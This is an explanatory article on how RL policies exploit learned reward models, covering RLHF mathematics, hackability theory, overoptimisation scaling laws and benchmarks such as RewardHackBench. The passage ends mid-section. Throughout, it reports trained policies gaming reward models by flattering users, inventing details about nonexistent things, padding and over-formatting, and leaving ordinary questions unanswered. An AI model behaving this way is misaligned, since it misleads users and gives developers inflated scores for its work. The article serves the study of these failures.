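# How policies exploit learned reward models in reinforcement learning, and what limits it

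## What is a learned reward model, and what does it mean to exploit one?

A learned reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt x, it defines a probability π(y|x) for every possible response y.

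A response's true reward, r, is how well it does what the developers want. Nobody can write r down as a formula, and people can judge it only slowly. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek reports training a reasoning model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses. A person who spent one minute judging each response would need about 44 working years. R1-Zero didn't need human judges because a program could check the answers to its tasks. Its successor, R1, also had to handle general questions, and for those DeepSeek fitted a reward model to 66,000 pairs of responses, which another language model had judged rather than people.

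### From comparisons to a score

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, because people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They give an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

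The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. To fit the learned reward r̂, developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected)). If the network scores the preferred response 2 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores it 2 lower, the loss is 2.13.

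Only differences between scores matter here, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so this ambiguity does no harm in standard training. The PRISM pair has a more troublesome ambiguity. The winning answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and one label is not enough to tell which of these qualities led to the preference.

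### Training against the score

Developers do not simply maximise r̂. They usually maximise

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy from which training starts and β sets the strength of a penalty for leaving it. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), summed over all responses y.

If the reference policy gives two responses 50% each and training shifts them to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Raising a one-in-a-million response to near certainty gives a divergence of about 13.8. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026. In practice, the penalty may constrain the policy only loosely. When DeepSeek trained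 R1-Zero, it set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps, so after the first 400 steps the penalty no longer measured the distance from the starting point.

The objective has an exact solution:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The policy π_β gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(r̂/β) and divided by the total Z, so that the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof that π_β is the only policy that maximizes the objective. For any policy π, the objective on one prompt equals −β · KL(π ‖ π_β) + β · log Z. The last term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π_β and positive otherwise. Real training only approaches π_β, but most of the problem is already present in the formula, because any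 error in r̂ enters the policy through an exponential.

### Three ways to grade one prompt

Suppose the South African question has just three possible responses, with these invented values:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward r | Learned reward r̂ | Trusted grader g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the right name and nothing else | 50% | 0 | 0 | correct |
| B: the right name, with a note on how recent the information is | 49.9% | 1 | 1 | correct |
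| C: a long, confident biography of a former president, presented as the current one | 0.1% | −1 | 5 | wrong |

The learned reward is accurate for A and B but far off for C, perhaps because long, confident answers won most of the comparisons. The trusted grader in this example is a person who looks up the office-holder; for other prompts it could be a proof checker or a held-out test suite. The grader judges C reliably but cannot tell A from B, so it is too narrow to train on alone. A person also cannot look up millions of answers.

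The exact solution gives the policy that results from each strength of penalty:

| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Expected r̂ | Expected r | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 61.6% | 0.9% | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 24.9% | 67.7% | 7.4% | 1.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 14.1% | 84.0% | 4.34 | −0.70 | 5.42 |

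With a strong penalty, the policy mostly moves from A to B, as the developers wanted. As the penalty weakens, more of the gain in learned reward comes from C. This is exploitation, which much of the literature calls reward hacking: the learned reward rises because of errors in the reward model, without a matching rise in true reward. True reward peaks at about 0.63, near β = 1.3. As the penalty weakens further, learned reward still climbs while true reward falls, which is called overoptimisation. Experiments with real language models show the same rise and fall in true reward.

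Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy does get better at raising r̂, even on new prompts, but the problem is what r̂ measures. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement-learning stage, because *DeepSeek-R1* found that more steps with them may lead to reward hacking.

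Exploitation can happen without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, developers draw N responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest learned reward. With four draws on the example prompt, C appears about 0.4% of the time and the expected true reward is 0.93, well above anything in the table. With 1,000 draws, C appears at least once 63% of the time and is selected whenever it appears, so the expected true reward falls to −0.26.

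Researchers often compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning by KL divergence, using the formula log N − (N − 1)/N for best-of-N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula gives only an upper bound. If a policy has two equally likely responses, one good and one bad, best-of-4 returns the bad one only when all four draws are bad, which happens one time in 16. The true divergence is 0.46, but the formula gives 0.64. For long texts, where the same response hardly ever comes up twice, the formula is nearly exact. Best-of-1,000 then has a divergence of about 5.9, so even a great deal of sampling produces only a modest divergence.

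### When can a proxy be hacked at all?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise condition under which an imperfect reward is safe to maximise. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected reward under one function and lower it under the other. Otherwise they are unhackable, and a switch within the set that raises expected reward under one function never lowers it under the other.

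Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's only choices are to clean each room or leave it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

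The two-room proxy that looked safe becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. They earn 1 and 0.9 under the proxy, but their true rewards are 1 and 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or if both put all policies in exactly the same order. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy does each thing, so if two reward functions are not trivial and do not agree completely, some change in policy will raise one and lower the other.

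A learned reward can fail this standard even if it ranks every individual response correctly. If three responses have true rewards 0, 1 and 3 and learned rewards 0, 2 and 3, then always giving the middle response beats a coin toss between the other two under r̂ (2 against 1.5) but loses to it under r (1 against 1.5). Considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible under r̂ does not help, because the theorem covers those too. For finite sets of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist, apart from a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified when it corrected the original theorem.

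However, the theorem shows only that a harmful swap of policies exists. It doesn't show how much true reward the swap would lose or whether training would find it. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable whether their disagreement is a millionth of a point or catastrophic. The definition is also symmetric, so a pair can count as hackable because the proxy underrates excellent behaviour, which training on the proxy is unlikely to reach. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

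Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition closer to what developers face. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which for language models is typically the reference policy, and they define hacking as optimising the proxy so that true reward falls below the base policy's level. On the example prompt, the correlation between r̂ and r under the reference policy is 0.93, which most people would accept as a good reward model. Yet at β = 0.5 the policy's true reward ends far below its starting point, which counts as hacking. At β = 1 the true reward is already past its peak but still above the starting point, so the policy does not count as hacking. For a developer deciding whether to train at all, the comparison with the starting point seems the more useful one, but they still can't estimate the loss without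 knowing something about the size and location of the errors.

### Where the errors come from

One source is estimation error, which arises when there are too few comparisons and the reward model fits accidents of the sample. This error is largest for rare types of response. If the comparison data consist of 66,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy, a type of response that this policy produces once in a million times will probably not appear in them, so the reward model has to extrapolate its score from other responses. More data of the same kind reduces this error, but only slowly for rare types.

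No amount of such data, however, removes misspecification. The network may be unable to represent the true reward, or the labels may be unable to express it. For example, if raters consistently reward a cautious tone whether or not the facts are right, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how each kind of feedback falls short. Human preferences reduce many context-dependent values to one number, AI judges pass on their own blind spots, and programs that check a final answer do not check how the policy reached it.

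Another problem is distribution shift. Developers fit the reward model to responses from the reference policy, then use it on responses from a policy that training keeps changing. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) compares the reward model that best fits the reference policy's responses with the one that best fits the current policy's responses. Once training has changed the policy, the two generally differ. Standard RLHF keeps using the first, so it may not reach the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

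Their argument also assumes misspecification. If the network could represent r exactly and the comparisons covered every response, unlimited data would determine the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, and it would no longer matter which responses the policy moved towards. In practice the three errors compound, because the policy moves towards responses where the data are sparse and the fit is poor. According to Lambert, it is still an open research question which error produces which familiar failure, such as flattery or padding.

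## How does a policy find the errors in a reward model?

A policy can exploit errors in a reward model without identifying them. It has no access to the true reward during training, so it can't separate the deserved part of a score from the error. Any procedure that selects high-scoring responses also selects errors that raise scores, and reinforcement learning then makes those responses more common.

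### Selection favours overrated responses

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest example. Suppose that the true reward r of a random response and the error r̂ − r in its learned reward r̂ are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The reward model is then right on average. But if we draw 100 responses and keep the one with the highest learned reward, that response has an average learned reward of about 3.5 and an average true reward of about 1.8, so about half of its score is error. A response can score highest because it is good or because it is overrated, but most often it is somewhat of both.

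For normal distributions like these, the expected true reward of a response with a given score is

E[r | r̂] = r̂ · Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(r̂ − r)).

If the true reward and the error have equal variances, the expected true reward is half the learned reward. If the error's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the fraction falls to a fifth, and the draw with the highest learned reward out of 100 has, on average, a learned reward of 5.6 and a true reward of 1.1. A noisier reward model therefore makes the apparent gain larger and the real gain smaller.

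In this example true reward never falls, however many responses one draws, because it remains a fixed fraction of a score that keeps rising. For true reward to fall, the very highest scores have to come from bad responses. Heavy-tailed errors can bring that about, and so can a single rare exploit, like response C in the South African example. Suppose that one response in 1,000 has a learned reward of 6 and a true reward of −3, while the rest are as before. The numbers are invented, but the calculation is exact up to rounding:

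| Draws | r̂ of winner, no exploit | r of winner, no exploit | Chance of drawing the exploit | r̂ of winner, with exploit | r of winner, with exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1% | 2.21 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 3.78 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | 5.48 | −1.01 |

True reward peaks at about 1.37, near 60 draws. Only about one ordinary response in 90,000 scores above 6, so the exploit is selected almost every time it appears. A developer could not detect the problem from the learned reward alone, because it is higher with the exploit than without it in every row. A developer who read 100 random responses would still have a 90% chance of missing the exploit.

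### Which behaviours grow

The same reasoning applies to any behaviour, such as flattery or the use of bullet points. Let g be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective changes the behaviour's frequency by

Cov(g, exp(r̂/β)) / Z,

where the covariance is over responses from the reference policy. For best-of-N the change is N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of reference responses that score no higher than the given one. Both formulas mean that a behaviour spreads if it is over-represented among the highest-scoring responses, whether or not it has any merit.

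When the penalty is strong, the first formula is approximately Cov(g, r̂)/β, so the direction of the change depends only on whether responses with the behaviour score higher on average than responses without it. When the penalty is weak, the highest scores dominate and the direction can reverse. Suppose that half of a policy's replies correct a user's mistake and half flatter the user. Every correction scores 1, while 99% of the flattering replies score 0 and the other 1% score 8. At β = 5, the share of flattery falls from 50% to 46%, but at β = 1 it rises to 92%. A developer who tested this reward model only with a strong penalty would conclude that it discourages flattery.

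### What training adds

Best-of-N draws every response from the same reference policy, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the policy and selects from the new policy's responses. Common algorithms have the policy write a group of responses to one prompt and give each an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If seven responses in a group of eight average zero and the eighth is the exploit that scores 6, the group's average is 0.75 and the exploit's advantage is 5.25. The best of eight ordinary responses in the same example would have an advantage of about 2. The update therefore weights the exploit more than twice as heavily as it would the best ordinary response, and the policy becomes more likely to produce the exploit again.

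A policy has to produce an exploit at least once before training can reinforce it. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps of 512 responses, 307,200 responses in all. At that batch size, an exploit that occurs in one of every 1,000 responses would appear about every second step, even before training made it more common. A one-in-a-million exploit would most likely never appear in the whole run, but would appear about five times in a run as long as R1-Zero's.

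A policy can also develop an exploit gradually during training. Because a neural network uses the same parameters for all its responses, reinforcing one response makes similar ones more likely, and the policy can reach in small steps a response it would never have produced at the start. Wang, Du and colleagues found an example. As a stand-in for the true reward, they used a gold reward, the average of two much larger reward models. To measure how much formatting contributed to a policy's excess of learned over gold reward, they removed the formatting from its responses without changing the words and scored them again. For a policy built on the Qwen model and trained against a Qwen-based reward model, formatting's share of the excess was negative at step 100 but had reached 35% by step 600. Formatting made no such contribution under best-of-N on the starting policy, with up to 256 draws. Searching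 for exploits before training by sampling heavily from the starting policy would therefore have missed the largest one that the researchers could identify by rule in this case.

### Errors that do no harm

Training doesn't reinforce every error. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors matter for policy gradients, the family of algorithms just described. They analysed a simplified case with one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty. If the responses have no features in common, training changes the logit of a response y (the number that the policy turns into its probability) at the rate

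π(y) · (r̂(y) − V),

where V is the policy's current average learned reward. The push on a response thus depends on how likely it already is and on how far its score lies above the average. From this they derive five cases:

| Error in the learned reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy can move to the bad response |
| A bad response gets a middling score and is likelier than the best one | Harmful: training can stall on it |
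| A response other than the best one gets a wrong score below the policy's average | Usually harmless: training makes the response rarer anyway |
| A very unlikely response gets a wrong score | Harmless for a limited training time |
| A mediocre response, likelier than the best one, gets a low score | Can help: training no longer stalls on it |

Stalling is the least familiar of these effects. In simulations by Shang and colleagues, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. Suppose the policy starts with a 10% probability of giving the mediocre response and a 0.1% probability of giving the best one. The average reward is then about −0.82, so the best response has the larger advantage, 1.82 against 1.62. But it is also 100 times rarer, so the push toward the mediocre response is 89 times as strong, and the policy moves toward that response first. Once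 the average reward has risen to nearly 0.8, the best response has an advantage of only 0.2 and an even smaller probability than at the start, so the policy is slow to move to it. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay grows without limit as the best response's starting probability shrinks. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy goes straight to the best one.

A bad response with a middling score can also trap the policy. This harm is hard to notice because progress slows without learned reward rising sharply as quality collapses, and a developer may blame the learning rate.

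In tests on Qwen3-1.7B, each prompt set two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only responses that met both could lead it to learn both. But with some pairs, the policy learned both constraints quickly from partial credit and failed without it.

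The result of Shang and colleagues, that errors on rare responses are harmless, covers a fixed period of training. It is consistent with the South African example, where response C went from 0.1% to 84% at β = 0.5, because the exact solution used there describes the end of training. The condition for their result becomes stricter very fast as the period gets longer. If the features have length one and the errors are as large as possible, guaranteeing that the erroneous rewards shift at most 1% of the policy's probability by time T requires the affected responses to start with a combined probability below 0.01 · exp(−10T). This limit is about 4.5 in ten million at T = 1 and about 2 in 100 billion at T = 2. The condition is sufficient and probably far from necessary, but it suggests that errors which are safe to ignore in a short run may not be safe in a long one.

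Reward models are usually tested by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons they rank correctly. The classification also helps explain why this measure predicts so little about how much training improves a policy. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each and compared ranking accuracy with a variant that ignores misrankings where every rejected response scores below the policy's average. The variant usually predicted the gain in quality better, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

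### What policies have found

The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts exploits by their target: surface features of the response, the reasoning behind it, the grader itself, or the tools and tests around it. They regard surface features as the most common target, and experiments with learned reward models support this. Wang, Du and colleagues searched 228 pairs of responses that had nearly equal gold reward but very different learned reward. In the overrated responses, they found formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries, lists of resources and disclaimers. Self-praise was rare, and they found no text addressed to the grader.

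By the end of the runs, between 41% and 66% of the gain in learned reward had no matching gain in gold reward. Gold reward levelled off and hardly fell, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty.

Response length grew most, from 218 to 847 tokens, when a Qwen policy trained against a reward model built on Llama. Length was associated with 14% to 30% of the amount by which learned reward exceeded gold reward, depending on the pairing. This estimate is correlational and overlaps with the share associated with formatting. Longer answers can also be better. Gold reward rose slightly with length for the Qwen policies, though it fell for the Llama policies.

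**Formatting.** The 35% share above applies to only one pairing of policy and reward model. Formatting explained 8% of the excess when a Llama policy trained against the Qwen reward model, and at most 4% with the Llama reward model. Heavy formatting is more general in public models. Wang, Du and colleagues studied three open series, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from each training stage. The share of heavily formatted responses rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed flat during training with program-checked rewards.

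Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They used factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Best-of-N made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

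Wang, Du and colleagues, on the other hand, saw almost no growth in sycophancy during reinforcement learning. Their reward models gave about the same score to replies that followed a wrong suggestion as to replies that didn't, although the gold reward scored the replies that followed it 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The covariance formula predicts this result, because a reward model that merely overlooks a flaw doesn't reinforce it. A flaw becomes more common when the reward model gives higher scores to replies that have it, as probably happened before OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it flattered users.

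Flattery and length may also be connected inside reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Beigi and colleagues that flattery and length exploits lie in nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representation, and that training a policy to exploit one also increases the other. The two do not always increase together. The same paper cites a case in which training a model to be warmer made it more sycophantic but shortened its responses.

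**Invention and evasion.** The most striking result in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* concerns two reward models that learned from the same pool of comparisons and had the same accuracy on held-out pairs, 79.8%. One was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Neither could check facts. The Qwen one gave higher scores to confident details, and the Llama one came to favour replies that put the question off. The researchers asked the trained policies about some 300 studies, laws, novels and towns that do not exist, and also asked them ordinary factual questions:

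| Policy | Invents details about things that don't exist | Leaves ordinary questions unanswered | Answers ordinary questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen, against the Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen, against the Llama reward model | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama, before training | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama, against the Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% | 30% |
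| Llama, against the Llama reward model | 30% | 98% | 2% |

The policies with invention rates of 97% and 100% already invented details most of the time before reinforcement learning began. The Llama reward model caused a larger change: policies trained with it mostly stopped answering and explained how to look the answer up. A developer would have rated the two reward models as equally good, yet they led to nearly opposite failures.

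Larger models exploit reward models too. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling patients and writing short stories. In both tasks, the learned reward kept rising while scores on an independent benchmark improved and then declined. The counselling score, on a scale from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of training. The writing score, out of 100, fell from 58.9 to 56.0.

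Researchers testing a method that penalises unwanted habits during training listed 20 that their policies had developed. The counselling policy trained without penalties opened about 60% of its replies with "Okay", up from almost none. It asked several questions at once, offered menus of options, explained the neuroscience behind a simple exercise, and assured patients that the exercise would be no burden. By the end of training, over 90% of its replies showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four. When one patient answered a question about irritation in three words, the policy replied with a recap of the conversation, a reminder about a family brunch, three bulleted exercises and two more questions.

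By the end of training, almost all of the story-writing policy's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Its other habits included sentimental epilogues, sceptics who are immediately convinced, and plots that escalate to a cosmic scale. The reasoning it wrote before each story also changed, although the reward model didn't score it. The share of reasoning texts that mentioned the internet forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

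Most of these habits would be harmless in a single reply, and a reader might well approve of them there. The damage comes from repetition, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect repetition across conversations. Baldo and colleagues gave the reward model up to four of the policy's own replies from the same conversation. The benchmark score still declined, and some of the same habits returned.

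OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case in ChatGPT, whose use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Responses in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward favoured outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other outputs for the same problem. The account doesn't describe the grader, but it was probably a learned model, since a fixed program could hardly have scored playfulness. Training applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's outputs then went into later training data, so the habit could outlast the reward. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used "goblin"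 more often than GPT-5.4 did.

### How common are the openings?

All these cases came to light after a policy had found them. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built RewardHackBench in *HARVE* to look for weaknesses directly. It contains 1,203 pairs of one good and one flawed response, with flaws that follow 13 patterns. For the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one with a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. In one example, the flawed answer to a tenant with a broken heating system cites a court case that appears to be invented. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark of general instructions.

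Eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. Guessing would give 50%. The averages hide large differences between patterns:

| Flaw | Average over the eight models | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses who has to prove the case | 97% | 87% | 100% |
| Cites invented sources | 77% | 34% | 98% |
| Leaves out part of a legal test | 62% | 46% | 79% |
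| Drops words such as "likely" and "generally" | 60% | 21% | 77% |

Larger models did not reliably score higher. The 20-billion-parameter model averaged 79.9%, lower than one model with 3 billion parameters and another with 8 billion. Each model preferred the flawed response in more than 30% of pairs for at least one pattern.

These figures count errors that a policy could exploit, but a policy may not exploit all of them. GPT-5-mini wrote most of the flawed legal answers, and a policy in training might never produce anything like them. By Shang and colleagues' reasoning, a misranked pair matters only if the flawed response scores above the policy's average and the policy is likely enough to write it. But dropping a "likely" takes no skill, and a policy will do it by accident many times in a long training run.

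Liu and colleagues also tried to close the openings without retraining. The reward models they studied compute a score as w · h, where h is the network's final internal state for a response and w is a fixed list of weights. For the three or four legal patterns that a model handled worst, they took the pairs that had fooled it and averaged the difference in h between the flawed and the good response. This gives one direction per pattern along which a response can gain undeserved score. Their edit, called HARVE, changes the weights to

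w_new = w − αPw,

where P projects onto the space that these directions span. With α = 1, moving along them no longer affects the score. The researchers chose α between 1.1 and 2.5, so that the edited models actively mark such responses down.

On the targeted patterns, the edit raised the rate of correct preferences by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuning methods. On the remaining patterns, three of the eight models became worse, by up to 1.9 points. The directions captured more than style. Removing only a general style component gave no improvement on average, and removing only the rest gave about 5 points, while removing the full directions in the same comparison gave nearly 17.

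There is reason to doubt that fixing a reward model's known errors is enough. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against an edited reward model, but Baldo and colleagues did train one against a repaired model. They added about 15,000 pairs to the roughly 30,000 they had used to train their counselling reward model. Each new pair contrasted a high-scoring reply that had none of the listed habits with a reply that had at least one. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new policy against the repaired model, its benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the habits it picked up differed from the first set.

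## How do optimisation pressure and the amount of data determine the true reward?

In the South African example, true reward rises and then falls as the KL penalty weakens. To find the turning point in a real training run, researchers have to measure true reward at many stages. Human judgements are too expensive for this, and they vary so much that researchers need many of them to detect a small difference.

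### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large, fixed reward model, the gold reward model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes pairs of responses to the same prompt.
2. The gold model scores both, and the higher-scoring response counts as preferred.
3. A smaller reward model learns from these comparisons alone, without the gold scores.
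4. The researchers optimise a policy against the smaller model and score its responses with both models.

The gold model's score is the true reward by definition, so the researchers could measure the true reward just by running the model. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The learned reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy usually had 1.2 billion. The researchers held back a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons for testing. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

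### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Two formulas fitted their curves:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this β is not the strength of the KL penalty. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the height.) With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which best-of-N reaches with about 147 draws. Gold reward is then one standard deviation above the start, and according to the formula, it falls back to zero when the divergence reaches 16.

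The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then falls more gradually than the best-of-N curve. It returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks, compared with 4 times for best-of-N. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 draws (a divergence of about 6), and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws (a divergence of about 10).

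Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants as different kinds of error. Independent normal noise removes a fixed share of every gain, so it lowers α but can't make gold reward fall. Gold reward falls only if errors grow as the policy moves away from the responses used to fit the reward model, and they attribute most of β to errors of this kind.

Larger reward models did better. Under best-of-N, both constants changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Under reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes, and only β shrank as the reward model grew. A small change in β can move the peak a long way. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence of 7.4 to 20.

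Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence and had almost the same gap between learned and gold reward. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher level. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same learned reward. Part of the change in a policy may be unrelated to the reward, so the same divergence can reflect very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. Plotting gold reward against learned reward instead of divergence made the methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

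Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. At a given distance, the penalty raised learned reward without a measurable gain in gold reward, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

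With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance (a loss of 0.693). Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and training on the same 2,000 four times gave 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but α and β did not follow a clean curve as the data increased.

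Later work found similar curves in other kinds of training. *Direct Preference Optimization* and its relatives train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to such methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula. The exact shape of the curve is therefore less certain than the finding that the true reward rises and then falls.

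In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) trained 44-million-parameter reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 gold-labelled comparisons, with and without flipping a quarter of the labels. As N grew, gold reward sometimes rose and then fell, sometimes fell from the start, and sometimes fell or stayed flat before rising late. The rise and fall was clearer with less data and with noisy labels.

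The same paper's theorem that the best-of-N curve changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward is too general. Let u be the share of reference responses with a lower learned score than a given response. If the true reward is 1 + sin(log(−log u)), the curve changes direction each time N grows about 23-fold. The theorem does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the learned score rises. This condition is plausible, but a developer can't check it from learned scores.

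### Two ceilings on the gain

Gao and colleagues' results left open how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) answers this for a simplified model. The model is similar to one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which is about agents that choose among outcomes.

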